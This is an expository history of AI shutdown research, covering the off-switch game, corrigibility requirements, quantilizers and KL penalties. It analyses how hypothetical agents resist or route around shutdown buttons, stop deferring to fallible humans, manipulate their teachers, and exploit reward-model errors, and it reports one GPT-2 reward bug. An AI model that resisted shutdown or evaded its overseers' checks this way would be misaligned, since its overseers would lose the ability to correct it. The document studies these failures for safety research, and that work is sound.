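In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell called the two "very similar models of the world" with different assumptions about the agent's beliefs. He said the agent in the 2015 model cannot learn anything more about utility.

This account is right about the mathematics, except that a press in the 2015 model need not be random. In the coin example, the agent arranges for the press to depend on the coin. But a press in that model can never show the agent that *N* was the wrong goal, because the agent has no other standard by which *N* could be wrong.

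### Mistakes by the human

The original game assumed that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve and that human errors follow a particular formula, in which people rarely get important decisions wrong. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) removed both assumptions by treating a human who sometimes errs as a rational player who sometimes has the opposite preferences. The robot's choice then depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each case.

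Waiting is therefore better than acting when the harm the human is expected to prevent exceeds the benefit she is expected to block by mistake. If she errs one time in ten in the example above, she prevents 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 units of harm and blocks 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 units of benefit. Waiting remains better as long as she errs less than a third of the time. The kind of error matters as well as the rate. A human who lets every bad action through is useless as a safeguard, but she gives the robot no reason to disable the switch as long as she never stops a good action. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) uses a different approach to reach a similar conclusion, that a robot with a fallible human will leave the switch alone only if it is somewhat uncertain about her preferences.

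The tolerance of one error in three depends on the robot being quite unsure. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, considers a robot deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its owner, Alice. The robot thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 0.9 × 45, or 40.5, if Alice is perfectly reliable, so asking gains only half a unit. If her answer has more than about a 1.2% chance of being misleading, the robot does better to book without asking. Her answer could mislead because of a noisy microphone, or because people sometimes lie about what they want, even to themselves.

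Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already shown that human error can make a robot stop deferring. Neth's example shows that a very small error is enough if the robot is confident. It also shows that the analogy with Good's theorem fails, because Good's agent chooses freely after hearing the answer, whereas a robot that defers has to do what the human decides. If the chance of a misleading answer is 2%, deferring to Alice is worth slightly less than 40, while listening to her and then choosing is worth exactly 40, because the robot will book the hotel whatever she says.

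Some agents would not even want information from the human. Good's theorem applies only to an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain it will revise its probabilities correctly. Neth points out that revising them exactly takes too much computation for realistic agents, and that any physical agent should allow for some chance of making a mistake. People might also prefer to build machines that give extra weight to the worst case, and such machines can have reason to avoid information because it might mislead them.

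A defender of the game can reply that a robot is right to ignore an unreliable human, as in the case of the toddler. Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took roughly this view in 2017, and *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate about whether such disobedience is desirable or a flaw. Neth accepts the reply if the robot started with sensible beliefs. But the game was supposed to save designers from having to write down the correct goal, and they now have to write down the correct initial beliefs about human preferences, which is presumably just as hard.

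### Mistakes in the robot's idea of what people want

Soares and colleagues had considered making an agent uncertain about its goal and rejected the idea. They argued that such an agent might change its apparent preferences as it learned, but would not let its programmers correct a mistake in the rule it learned by. They imagined an agent told to maximize everybody's internal satisfaction, whatever turns out to produce it. The agent would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would resist any attempt to stop it from drugging people.

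Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gave worked examples of this objection. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the Berkeley group's general model of a robot that learns a human's goal by interacting with her.) In one example, a risky action is worth 2 or −50 to the human, each with probability one half, and a safe action is worth 1. The human knows the risky action's value and advises the robot. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error that leads the robot to believe the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. The faulty robot is still uncertain, but both values it considers are better than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human advises and ignores a later instruction to shut down. In 5% of cases, the robot has this fault and the risky action is worth −50, which is enough to make the robot harmful on average, whatever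 strategy the human follows.

Theorem 1 does not apply here, because it assumes that the robot's beliefs about the human's utility are correct. Carey then replaced the robot's choice about shutdown with a hard-coded rule that it must obey. The human can now advise the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which is worth 0.9 on average. But if the robot can find a route that avoids the point where the button works, the faulty version takes it. Utility indifference helps only if the detour leaves the robot worse off. If the detour brings a trivial benefit, perhaps because the robot can use the button's parts for something else, the robot still takes it.

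Carey concluded that shutdown should depend on a small piece of code that programmers can check thoroughly, so that shutdown works despite serious errors elsewhere. Carey also wanted the robot to have no incentive to remove that code and a slight incentive to keep it. Carey thought it quite feasible to describe such a system within the Berkeley framework, so Carey's objection is to relying on uncertainty alone.

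The Berkeley group studied a related kind of error in what Hadfield-Menell calls the obedience game. In each of many rounds, the human recommends an action and the robot decides whether to follow the advice. If the robot's model of her preferences includes irrelevant features, the robot gradually learns to ignore them. If the model leaves out features she cares about, the robot can become confidently wrong and may disobey her even in the first round. Hadfield-Menell advised in the AXRP interview that unless a robot's designers think they have identified the relevant features, it should simply obey rather than decide for itself, at least for a long initial period. Milli and colleagues proposed a test for this, in which the robot obeys for a time and checks how well its model predicts the human's advice. Carey replied that a faulty model can pass. If the robot cannot tell two actions apart,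 it may predict perfectly that the human will recommend "the action" and then always carry out the wrong one.

The most general form of the objection is Yudkowsky's argument about *fully updated deference*. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it and prints an exchange with Russell, who founded CHAI, the Berkeley center behind this research. The off-switch game leaves out the robot's option to refuse to be switched off, keep studying people until it has learned all it can, and then act on its conclusions. In the earlier example, deferring to a human who errs one time in ten is worth 6.8, while a robot that could stay on and discover the action's true value would get 8. People benefit if the robot's way of learning is sound, but otherwise it ends up pursuing the wrong goal, and nothing they do with the switch counts as new evidence.

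Russell replied that continuing to observe is itself an action that people might object to, for example if the robot is blocking a railway line, so a robot that is unsure whether they mind should still let them stop it. He added that it could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given the true one zero probability from the start. And if its final goal were only slightly wrong, he argued, people would probably still be far better off than they could make themselves. Yudkowsky answered that the robot will stop deferring once more evidence is not worth collecting, even if it is still uncertain, and that it can predict this and protect itself beforehand. He also expected any learning rule that people now know how to write down to end up far from human values.

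Hadfield-Menell replied differently when the interviewer on AXRP raised a similar point. He said that the robot always has something left to learn if people's preferences drift, and that nobody needs an off switch if the robot has resolved its uncertainty correctly. He added that it is probably a mistake to build systems that behave in the limit as perfectly rational agents.

Both sides accept that a robot has no reason to defer to people once it has nothing left to learn from them. According to Astral Codex Ten, they disagree about whether it could reach that point with a wrong idea of human preferences that nobody can correct. Russell gives reasons to think this is unlikely or not very harmful, but he does not give a robot in that position a reason to accept shutdown, which is what Soares and colleagues were asking for.

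### What is shared and what is new in each

"Corrigibility" and "The Off-Switch Game" both start from the claim that an agent with a fixed goal will usually resist shutdown. Both take this from Stephen Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that most goals give an agent reasons to preserve itself. Both model the problem with one agent, one button and a chance to interfere, and both try to remove the agent's motive for interfering instead of putting obstacles in its way.

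Their solutions have little in common. Wängberg and colleagues list indifference and uncertainty as separate approaches to corrigibility, and the 2018 literature review does the same. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) discusses the corrigibility paper and the work on uncertain rewards under one heading, as contributions to a single problem. Measured against the five requirements of 2015, the two approaches succeed in different places:

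| Requirement | Utility indifference | Off-switch game |
|---|---|---|
| Shuts down after a press | Yes | Assumed in the rules |
| No incentive to prevent a press | Only partly: it will not pay to prevent one, but may try to prevent presses that follow good news | Yes, if the robot is unsure enough and the human reliable enough |
| No incentive to cause a press | No: it builds the arm | Yes, if the human is reliable enough |
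| Successors obey the button too | No | Not in the model |
| Otherwise pursues its normal goal | Yes, as if nobody will ever press the button | Replaces the fixed goal with the human's preferences |

The off-switch game also gives the robot no move that influences the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left manipulation for future work, although they expected the value of the information in the human's decision to discourage it. Soares and colleagues had defined corrigibility to include not manipulating people, but their proposal did not achieve this either.

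MIRI's distinct contribution, made jointly with Armstrong, is therefore the list of requirements and the proof that a natural solution fails some of them. Armstrong alone proposed the compensating term, in 2010. The Berkeley group contributed conditions under which a robot has a reason to want human oversight, and a way to calculate how much human error it would take to remove that reason. Their off-switch game doesn't include the requirements that successors keep the button and that the button work when the designers have misdescribed what people want, so anyone who had only the game would still have had to think of both.

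## Did the off-switch game depend on MIRI's work, and who else was close?

The Berkeley researchers took the shutdown problem from Soares and colleagues and credited them at the time. But they could have learned from Omohundro's 2008 work that machines may resist shutdown, and they built their solution mostly from work on robots that learn what people want. MIRI's lead time therefore differs between parts of the idea.

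### What the Berkeley group took from MIRI

In his 2021 interview on AXRP, Hadfield-Menell said that the off-switch game had two sources. One was the corrigibility paper, which inspired him and his coauthors to translate some of its ideas into their own framework, where a robot helps a human whose goal it has to learn. The other was Russell's conversations about the dangers of advanced AI with AI researchers, who kept saying that people could turn a dangerous system off. The Berkeley group thought it was clear that a system with a task to finish has an incentive to prevent this, but their colleagues often missed it.

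Documents from 2016 support these memories of where the idea came from, which might be unreliable after five years. In *The Off Switch*, a talk at a MIRI program that year, Hadfield-Menell quoted the 2015 paper's four-part definition of corrigibility and titled a run of slides "The Shutdown Problem". He wanted a robot that does at least as well by leaving its off switch alone as by disabling it or turning itself off. These conditions match two of the 2015 requirements, that an agent have no incentive to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed and none to cause it to be pressed. In the published game, the robot's incentive to leave the switch alone, Δ, is the smaller of its margins over those two alternatives, so MIRI's problem helped to shape the quantity that the Berkeley theorems are about.

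Hadfield-Menell also explained in the talk why three simpler fixes fail. Penalizing bad actions one by one requires designers to list them all in advance. Designers could instead make the robot believe that shutdown always happens at the right moment, but either the belief is false or nobody needs the switch. Indifference, which Soares and colleagues proposed, gives the robot no incentive to keep the switch working, and Hadfield-Menell offered the cooperative game as a way to supply one.

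The published paper looks less indebted to MIRI. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues opened with Turing, left the word "corrigible" out of their theorems, and described the 2015 paper as an initial step in formalizing Omohundro's argument. They did include a version of the game meant to represent the 2015 problem, in which the human presses the switch at random. Still, anyone who read only the published version would probably underestimate how much the group had used MIRI's problem as a starting point.

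Russell's debates matter more to the question of what would have happened without MIRI. "The Off-Switch Game" cites a September 2015 article on the views of Facebook's AI expert for the claim that a machine won't resist shutdown unless somebody programs it to preserve itself. Russell would have kept encountering this claim if MIRI had never existed, and Hadfield-Menell told the AXRP podcast that the answer was "frankly not that hard to show with math".

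But hardly anyone else in academic AI was looking for that answer. Hadfield-Menell recalled that few AI researchers knew much about AI safety in 2015, that the subject was somewhat taboo, and that some of his group's reasons for developing their general model would not have passed peer review. Russell was also one of MIRI's research advisors, so even the most likely independent route to the answer was not wholly separate from MIRI.

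### Precursors from Turing to Omohundro

In a BBC radio talk in 1951, Alan Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", and said that the human species should feel humbled even so. In another talk from about the same time, he said that machines would probably take control at some stage. He did not ask whether such a machine would let anybody turn it off.

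In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Wiener (1960) argued that the switch might fail because a machine can work faster than people can follow, so they "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". His example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before the owner learned that production should have stopped six months earlier. He also warned that people should be quite sure the purpose they put into such a machine is the one they really want.

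Wiener therefore described a good part of the shutdown problem, a machine with the wrong goal and a switch that doesn't help. But nothing in the factory resists the owner, who lacks the information to press the switch in time. Wiener came closest to the idea of resistance when he compared machines with slaves. Masters want their slaves to be both intelligent and obedient, he wrote, but nobody can be completely both, and clever Greek slaves must often have controlled their Roman owners. He did not trace such resistance to the machine's goal. The Berkeley group's off-switch game added a robot that disables the switch.

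Omohundro's 2008 paper pointed out that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep running and to keep that goal, because it will achieve less of the goal if somebody shuts it down or gives it a different one. The paper contained the whole observation about incentives, but not a formal model of a switch. Russell's line about the coffee appeared in *Scientific American* in June 2016, more than a year after the corrigibility paper. The line made the argument easier to remember, but it is not evidence that Russell reached the argument independently.

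Omohundro counts as outside the agent foundations program. He was not on MIRI's staff, and he presented the argument at the first conference on artificial general intelligence, five years before the program began in 2013. Yudkowsky published a related argument the same year, and Soares and colleagues cite both. Very few people were writing about such risks then, so either may have influenced the other. Any such influence would involve MIRI's early writing on AI risk in general rather than the agent foundations program.

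Most of the reasoning behind the Berkeley group's first theorem is older still. It appears in Good's theorem on the value of free information, which dates from 1967, 49 years before the off-switch game. Good's theorem doesn't involve a robot or an off switch, and AI researchers had a reason not to apply it to an agent's own goal. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain, a standard agent can ignore uncertainty about its reward if it can never learn more about that reward. If an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, the agent behaves exactly as if the action were certainly worth the average, +4. When a human controls an off switch, the agent can learn more, because the human's decision is evidence about what the action is worth.

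The last step was therefore much easier than the 49 years suggest. There was no question to apply the theorem to until somebody treated shutdown as an event that an agent could reason about and act on. Soares and colleagues had posed that question clearly by 2014, but the skeptics in Russell's debates were also raising a rough version of it.

The remaining ingredient was a robot that is unsure of its own objective, and the Berkeley group had several sources for that idea. They cite Fern and colleagues (2014), who modeled a digital assistant that has to infer its user's goal, and Daniel Dewey, who proposed in 2011 that agents should learn an uncertain utility function. Dewey wrote that paper at MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. But Russell had worked on inferring goals from behavior since the late 1990s, and the group released its own general model of a robot learning a human's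 goal a few months before the game.

The off-switch game's solution, uncertainty about the goal, did not come from the corrigibility paper. Soares and colleagues had rejected that approach, and they may yet be right, given the objections to the game.

### Armstrong and the route through Oxford

Armstrong came closest to the shutdown problem before MIRI did. In his 2010 report on indifference, he let a chance event, such as a quantum measurement, set off the explosives, and proved that an indifferent AI's decisions before the event would not depend on the event's probability. He also discussed an early form of the requirement that successors obey the button. He expected an AI that rewrites itself to keep the indifference in each new version, but warned that this was not guaranteed and would take great care to maintain.

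Arbital describes Armstrong's proposal as the first for solving the shutdown problem, or any technical part of corrigibility, and says it failed. There was no obvious motive to credit Oxford on a site so close to Yudkowsky, and the account fits the dates.

Whether Armstrong counts as an outsider depends on the year. In 2010 he worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, and the agent foundations program did not exist. But on the danger that an AI would seize the detonator, he cited Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, and a forthcoming paper he was writing with three Oxford colleagues. Part of the problem therefore probably came to him from Yudkowsky. He coauthored the corrigibility paper in 2014, and by 2016 MIRI counted him among its research associates.

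There is good evidence that Armstrong would have carried on without MIRI. At the same conference as the corrigibility paper, he presented his own work on a neighboring problem in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015). An agent that learns its values from people has a motive to manipulate what they teach it, because it judges possible lessons by its current values. Armstrong worked out when this happens for some types of agent and gave an example of an indifferent agent that avoids it. According to Soares and colleagues, his version of indifference avoids one failure of theirs, in which the agent is willing to build machinery that ignores the button. An agent with Armstrong's version still acts on false beliefs and takes bad gambles.

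*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind, is a mixed case. It studies how interruptions affect a machine that learns by trial and error. Suppose a warehouse robot earns 6 for sorting a box indoors and 10 for fetching one from outside. On half of its trips outside, somebody carries it back in before it reaches the box. If the robot learns from its average results, fetching seems to be worth only 5, so it learns to stay indoors because of the interruptions.

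*Off-policy* learning methods avoid this. They credit each step with the value of the best step that could follow, even if the robot did not get to take it, so the robot still learns that fetching is worth 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summarize the result as showing that such methods can learn the best policy for the given reward as if nobody had interfered, provided there are some limits on how often people interrupt. They call this result complementary to their own work on when a robot will let people turn it off.

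Orseau's involvement shows that by 2016 a researcher at a leading AI company thought interruption was worth studying, and anyone who trains robots could run into the problem without a theory of superintelligence. But the paper adapts indifference, which Orseau's coauthor had invented, to agents that learn over many steps. The paper is evidence that DeepMind might have reached some version of the shutdown problem unaided, but fairly weak evidence about when.

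### The word and the problem

The word "corrigibility" came from Robert Miles, who later became known for his videos on AI safety, rather than from MIRI. In May 2014 Yudkowsky asked on Facebook for a name for the idea, and Miles suggested "corrigible reasoning". MIRI announced corrigibility as a new problem area five months later. Years afterwards Yudkowsky remembered coining the term himself. When another researcher found the old thread, Yudkowsky agreed that Miles had invented the word, but asked people to distinguish it from the concept, which MIRI had already been discussing when Miles suggested the name.

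Because of this distinction, later use of the word "corrigibility" is weaker evidence of MIRI's influence than work that starts from the five requirements. In 2017 Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, used the word in what he called the broadest possible sense, which covered agents that actively help people to stay informed and in control. Little of this resembles the shutdown button, so a paper that uses the word may not draw on the 2015 theorems at all.

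*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* does so, and shows what each group contributed. Nayebi takes the definition of success from Soares and colleagues and the setting from the Berkeley group, modified so that the robot and the human each see only part of the situation. He proves that no agent maximizing a single ordinary reward can satisfy all five requirements across a broad class of environments. He instead uses five separate utilities, weighted so that a gain on a lower one can never make up for a loss on a higher one. From highest to lowest, they cover waiting for the human, keeping the switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task.

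The requirement that successors obey the button has no meaning in a one-round game, so Nayebi had to extend the game to many rounds and to agents that create other agents. He also proved that being corrigible and beneficial are logically independent. A robot can obey every shutdown command and still do harm on average, or do good on average while resisting shutdown. The original off-switch game does not separate the two, because its robot defers only when it expects deferring to benefit the human. The 2015 paper introduced the requirement that a machine accept shutdown whether or not it expects any benefit, and Nayebi still needed that requirement eleven years later.

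Other recent authors also treat that paper as the starting point. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) defends building AI systems that have shutdown as their goal, and tries to answer Soares and colleagues' objection that such systems would manipulate people into pressing the button. Nalisnick's University of Amsterdam lecture, *The Off-Switch Problem*, covers the corrigibility paper first, then the off-switch game, then 2023 work on human control.

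This continuing use shows that the formulation is useful and that nothing has replaced it. It is weaker evidence that nobody else would have produced something similar, because researchers usually build on the first clear statement of a problem instead of writing their own.

### How much sooner did each part arrive?

The ranges that follow are editorial judgments, and none of the people involved has proposed them.

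MIRI's program has a lead time of 0 to 1 year for noticing that machines have an incentive to resist shutdown. The low end is more likely, because Omohundro had published the argument before the program existed. The high end allows for the time the argument took to reach ordinary AI researchers. The off-switch game was partly an attempt to convince them, and it might have come a little later without the corrigibility paper. But the effect was probably small, since Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that the off-switch paper did not really win over the people he and his coauthors had been arguing with.

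MIRI made the most difference by posing the shutdown problem formally. Its lead time is zero for the basic model of an agent, a trigger and a motive to interfere, which Armstrong had in 2010. The full problem adds a goal that may be wrong, successors that must also obey, and a list of requirements for testing proposals. A reasonable range for the lead time on the full problem is 2 to 8 years from October 2014.

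The case for 2 years is that Armstrong already had most of the pieces and was still working on them, and Orseau and the Berkeley group were both studying off switches by 2016. Any of them might have written a similar list by the end of that year. The case for 8 years is that none of them is known to have done so independently. The Berkeley group left successors out of their game even though they had read the requirements, which suggests the omission would have lasted longer if they hadn't. By about 2022 many more people were working on AI safety, including philosophers and specialists in causal models, and it is hard to believe they would all have missed the problem for much longer.

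For the solution by uncertainty, MIRI's lead time is 0 to 2 years. "Corrigibility" rejected that solution, so MIRI can only have brought it forward by giving the Berkeley group a problem to apply it to. The lead time is close to 0 if Russell's debates would have given the group the same problem at about the same time, since they already had the robot model and the theorem they needed. It is closer to 2 years if they would first have spent a year or two on other uses of their model, such as robots that interpret badly written reward functions, before turning to the off switch.

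## Do quantilizers and KL penalties do the same thing, and did one lead to the other?

Quantilizers and KL penalties both keep an agent close to trusted behavior so it can't fully exploit mistakes in its objective. A quantilizer limits how much more likely any single action can become, while a KL penalty limits only an average over all the agent's actions, so a rare disaster can become common while that average stays modest. The KL penalty came from control theory, and the researchers who brought it into language models cited control theory and each other, not MIRI.

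### What a quantilizer guarantees

Suppose a company wants an AI to choose its advertising campaigns. The AI has a base distribution, which is roughly how often the company's staff would choose each possible campaign, and a utility function that predicts sales. A maximizer would run the campaign with the highest predicted sales, even a fraudulent one that almost no employee would consider. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 ranks the campaigns by predicted sales and keeps the top ones that together make up 10% of the base distribution. It then picks one of these at random, favoring those that staff would choose more often.

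Let γ(*a*) be the probability of action *a* under the base distribution, and *Q*(*a*) its probability under the quantilizer. An action in the top fraction has *Q*(*a*) = γ(*a*)/*q*, and an action below it has *Q*(*a*) = 0. If an action falls across the cutoff, it gets something in between. So for every action:

*Q*(*a*) ≤ γ(*a*) / *q*

With *q* = 0.1, no campaign can become more than ten times as likely as it was among the staff.

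Now let *c*(*a*) be a cost that the utility function leaves out, such as harm to customers, and suppose it is never negative. The quantilizer's expected cost is the sum of *Q*(*a*) × *c*(*a*) over all actions. Putting the larger number γ(*a*)/*q* in place of *Q*(*a*) can only increase the sum, which gives:

expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected cost under the base distribution

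If the staff's campaigns do an average of $1,000 of harm, the quantilizer's do at most $10,000 on average. With *q* = 0.01 the limit would be $100,000. This holds even if nobody has measured the harm or thought of it.

Taylor also proved that no other rule gets more utility while keeping the same guarantee. If a rule makes some action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was, it breaks the guarantee under a cost function that assigns a cost only to that action. A rule that keeps the guarantee for every possible cost function must therefore stay within the 1/*q* cap on every action. Within that cap, a rule gets the most utility by giving the highest-ranked action as much probability as the cap permits, then the next, and so on until the probability runs out, which is what a quantilizer does. LessWrong's *Quantilization* dates Taylor's post on this result to 28 September 2015, two months before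 MIRI announced the paper.

MIRI presented the quantilizer as a formal version of *satisficing*, which means settling for an option that is good enough. A well-known objection to satisficing is that an agent that only needs a good enough result might build a maximizer to get it. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this if the base distribution almost never includes such a step. Similarly, a quantilizer meant to reduce cancer rates is unlikely to give people some other fatal illness if that plan is rare in the base distribution, even though the plan might score very well.

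### Where the guarantee gives little protection

The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. To do much better than the staff, the AI needs a small *q*, but the limit on harm grows in proportion to 1/*q*. At *q* = 0.0001, the limit is 10,000 times the staff's average harm.

The requirement that costs are never negative also weakens the guarantee, because benefits cannot offset harms. Suppose half of all ordinary campaigns benefit the wider economy by $1 million and the other half harm it by $1 million, so the staff do no harm on balance. The guarantee counts only the harm, which averages $500,000 across all campaigns. With *q* = 0.1, it therefore allows an expected loss of up to $5 million, which is more than any campaign can cause. If the harmful campaigns also sell better, the quantilizer will choose them without the beneficial ones that used to offset them. MIRI acknowledged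 that quantilizers behave badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

Repeated choices cause a different problem, which MIRI also acknowledged. Imagine an AI that has to buy or sell one share every minute, with a coin flip as its base distribution. With *q* = 0.5 it always takes the better option, which only doubles that option's probability each time. But after 20 minutes it has produced one particular sequence of trades with certainty, and coin flips would produce that sequence only about once in a million tries. If some harm depends on the whole sequence, a limit on each trade won't prevent it. For example, another computer might record the trades as ones and zeros and run the result as a program.

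The AI could instead quantilize whole sequences, which would restore the cap. But with *q* = 0.5 it would choose at random from the better half of all possible sequences and lose most of the benefit of trading well each minute.

A version of this problem arises in language models because they generate text one word or word fragment at a time. Doubling the probability of each of 20 words can make a sentence about a million times as likely. Developers who train a model in stages can also run into the problem if they measure each stage against the model from the previous stage. With a cap of 100 per stage, two stages can together make an output 10,000 times as likely as it was at the start.

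### How a KL penalty works

Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a trained policy π and a reference policy ρ, it is

KL(π, ρ) = the sum over all outputs *y* of π(*y*) × ln(π(*y*)/ρ(*y*))

To calculate the KL divergence, the probability the trained policy gives each output is divided by the probability the reference policy gives it. The divergence is the natural logarithm of this ratio, averaged over the outputs the trained policy produces, and is measured in *nats*. It is zero when the two policies are identical and never negative. A quantilizer makes the actions it takes 1/*q* times as likely as the base distribution does, so its divergence from that distribution is ln(1/*q*), or about 4.6 nats when *q* = 0.01.

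Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied a KL penalty to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They showed people four continuations of a text, asked which was best, and trained a *reward model* to predict the answers. They then trained the language model to get a high score, with a charge for becoming different from the original:

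*R*(*y*) = *r*(*y*) − β × ln(π(*y*)/ρ(*y*))

Here *r*(*y*) is the reward model's score, ρ is the original language model and β scales the penalty. The average of *R* over the policy's outputs is the expected score minus β times the KL divergence.

The policy that maximizes this average has a simple form. Each output's probability is its probability under the original model, multiplied by *e* to the power *r*(*y*)/β, and then divided by a constant *Z* that makes the probabilities add up to 1:

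π\*(*y*) = ρ(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

We can see why by solving this equation for *r*(*y*), which gives *r*(*y*) = β ln(π\*(*y*)/ρ(*y*)) + β ln *Z*. Substituting that into the formula for *R* and averaging gives β ln *Z* − β × KL(π, π\*). The first term is the same for every policy, so the average is greatest when KL(π, π\*) is zero, which happens only when π and π\* are identical.

To see how this differs from quantilizing, suppose a model can give a plain reply, a good reply or a strange one. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 5, but the 5 is a mistake.

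| Reply | Original model | Quantilizer, *q* = 0.1 | KL penalty, β = 1 | KL penalty if the strange reply scores 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70% | 0% | 24% | 0.3% |
| Good | 29% | 90% | 27% | 0.4% |
| Strange | 1% | 10% | 50% | 99.3% |

The quantilizer uses only the ranking, so it gives the strange reply 10% of the time however high the score is. Under a KL penalty, the size of the score matters, so the strange reply becomes more likely the more the reward model overrates it. But the KL penalty also lets a policy make full use of a high score that is correct. If the third reply were brilliant instead of strange, the quantilizer would still give it only 10% of the time.

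Jaques and colleagues tried both the KL penalty and a simpler method, which adds the logarithm of an output's original probability to its score. The best policy under the simpler method always gives the output with the highest total. In the example, the totals are about −0.4, −0.2 and 0.4, so the model would always give the strange reply. The full KL penalty spreads the probability over all three outputs because it also rewards variety.

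### A cap on every action or only on the average

Suppose some disaster has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the base distribution, and the proxy mistakenly gives it the highest score. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 can make the disaster at most 100 times as likely, which is 1 in 100.

How likely could a policy make the disaster if it were allowed the same KL divergence, 4.6 nats? The cheapest way to give the disaster probability *p* is to scale down everything else evenly. The divergence is then

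*p* × ln(*p*/0.0001) + (1 − *p*) × ln((1 − *p*)/0.9999)

and it reaches 4.6 nats when *p* is about 57%. The disaster has become more than 5,700 times as likely, but the logarithm of 5,740 is only 8.7. Weighted by how often the disaster happens, it adds about 5 nats to the average, and the other outputs, which have become less likely, bring the total back down to 4.6.

A policy trained with a KL penalty moves toward the disaster only if the reward model scores the disaster highly. If every other output had the same score, the disaster would need a score about 9.5β higher to reach a probability of 57%. In practice, some other outputs also score well and take up probability, so the disaster would usually need an even higher score. But the method doesn't rule out such a score, and someone who has set the KL limit can't tell from the limit alone whether the disaster has received one.

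*Best-of-n sampling* is a simple alternative that needs no further training of the policy. The model produces *n* outputs, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. This can't make any output more than *n* times as likely as before, because an output has to appear among the *n* samples to be chosen. Best-of-100 therefore has the same cap as a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01. It does slightly worse under that cap, as Taylor's theorem about quantilizers implies. On average, its choice ranks at about the 99.0th percentile of the base distribution, compared with the 99.5th for the quantilizer.

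The KL divergence of best-of-*n* is at most ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or 3.6 nats for 100 samples. It takes 271 samples to reach 4.6. At that level, best-of-*n* falls between the other two methods, although much nearer to the quantilizer:

| Disaster's probability under the base distribution | Most a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 can give it | Most best-of-271 can give it | Most a policy within 4.6 nats can give it |
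|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 2.7% | 57% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01% | 0.03% | 38% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.00001% | 0.00003% | 25% |

Under the quantilizer and best-of-*n*, a disaster that starts out 1,000 times rarer stays about 1,000 times rarer. Its rarity gives little protection under a KL limit, because the divergence depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the new and original probabilities.

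Ziegler and colleagues allowed 6 nats of KL divergence when they trained GPT-2 to write vivid descriptions and 10 nats when they trained it to write happy continuations. A quantilizer that used 10 nats would have a *q* of about 1 in 22,000. At that setting, neither method rules out a policy that always produces the 1-in-10,000 disaster. But if a disaster starts at a probability of 1 in a billion, the quantilizer could raise that probability only to about 1 in 45,000, while a policy within 10 nats could raise it to about 52%.

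Their experiments also accidentally tested how well a KL penalty protects against a reward that is completely wrong. A bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty, but in a way that still kept the model close to natural language. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only sexually explicit text, whatever the prompt. The penalty kept the text fluent but didn't stop the model from learning this behavior.

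A less dramatic example comes from the models they trained to summarize Reddit posts. The original model copied the first three words of a post into its summary 1.3% of the time, and the trained model did so 28.3% of the time. The KL penalty thus allowed a 22-fold increase in this copying, which the raters seem to have rewarded partly because it is easy to check. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 could not have copied those words more than 13% of the time. But copying also made the summaries more truthful. The researchers judged 26 of 30 summaries from the trained model to be accurate, against 6 of 30 from the original, and a strict cap might have prevented some of that improvement.

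A cap is harder to build into a trained model than a penalty. With *q* = 0.01, a system can quantilize by drawing several hundred samples and choosing at random from the top 1%. With *q* at 1 in 22,000, it would need tens of thousands of samples per answer, while a model trained with a KL penalty needs only one. A commenter on the newsletter of the research organization Forethought called how to train a quantilizer an open problem. LessWrong's page describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build.

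### When the highest scores are mostly mistakes

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) found that whether a KL penalty fails completely depends on how common very large errors are in the reward. Errors are *heavy-tailed* if extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve, as with earthquake sizes and personal fortunes.

Suppose a flaw in a reward model gives a score of 1 million to an output that the original language model produces once in a trillion attempts. A policy that produces this output once in every 1,000 answers raises its average score by 1,000. Its KL divergence from the original is only about 0.02 nats because it behaves like the original the other 999 times, which is also why its answers are no better than before. If the reward model's errors instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the largest error in a trillion attempts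 would be around 7. Producing that output once in every 1,000 answers would add only 0.007 to the average score, which is less than the KL penalty of 0.02 when β = 1.

Kwa and colleagues proved the general version of this. If the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence, but are no more useful than the original model. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, relaxing the penalty makes the best policy more and more useful. They also measured the tails of some existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors. So their result is a warning about rewards that future systems might use, and doesn't show that KL penalties were failing in this way in 2024.

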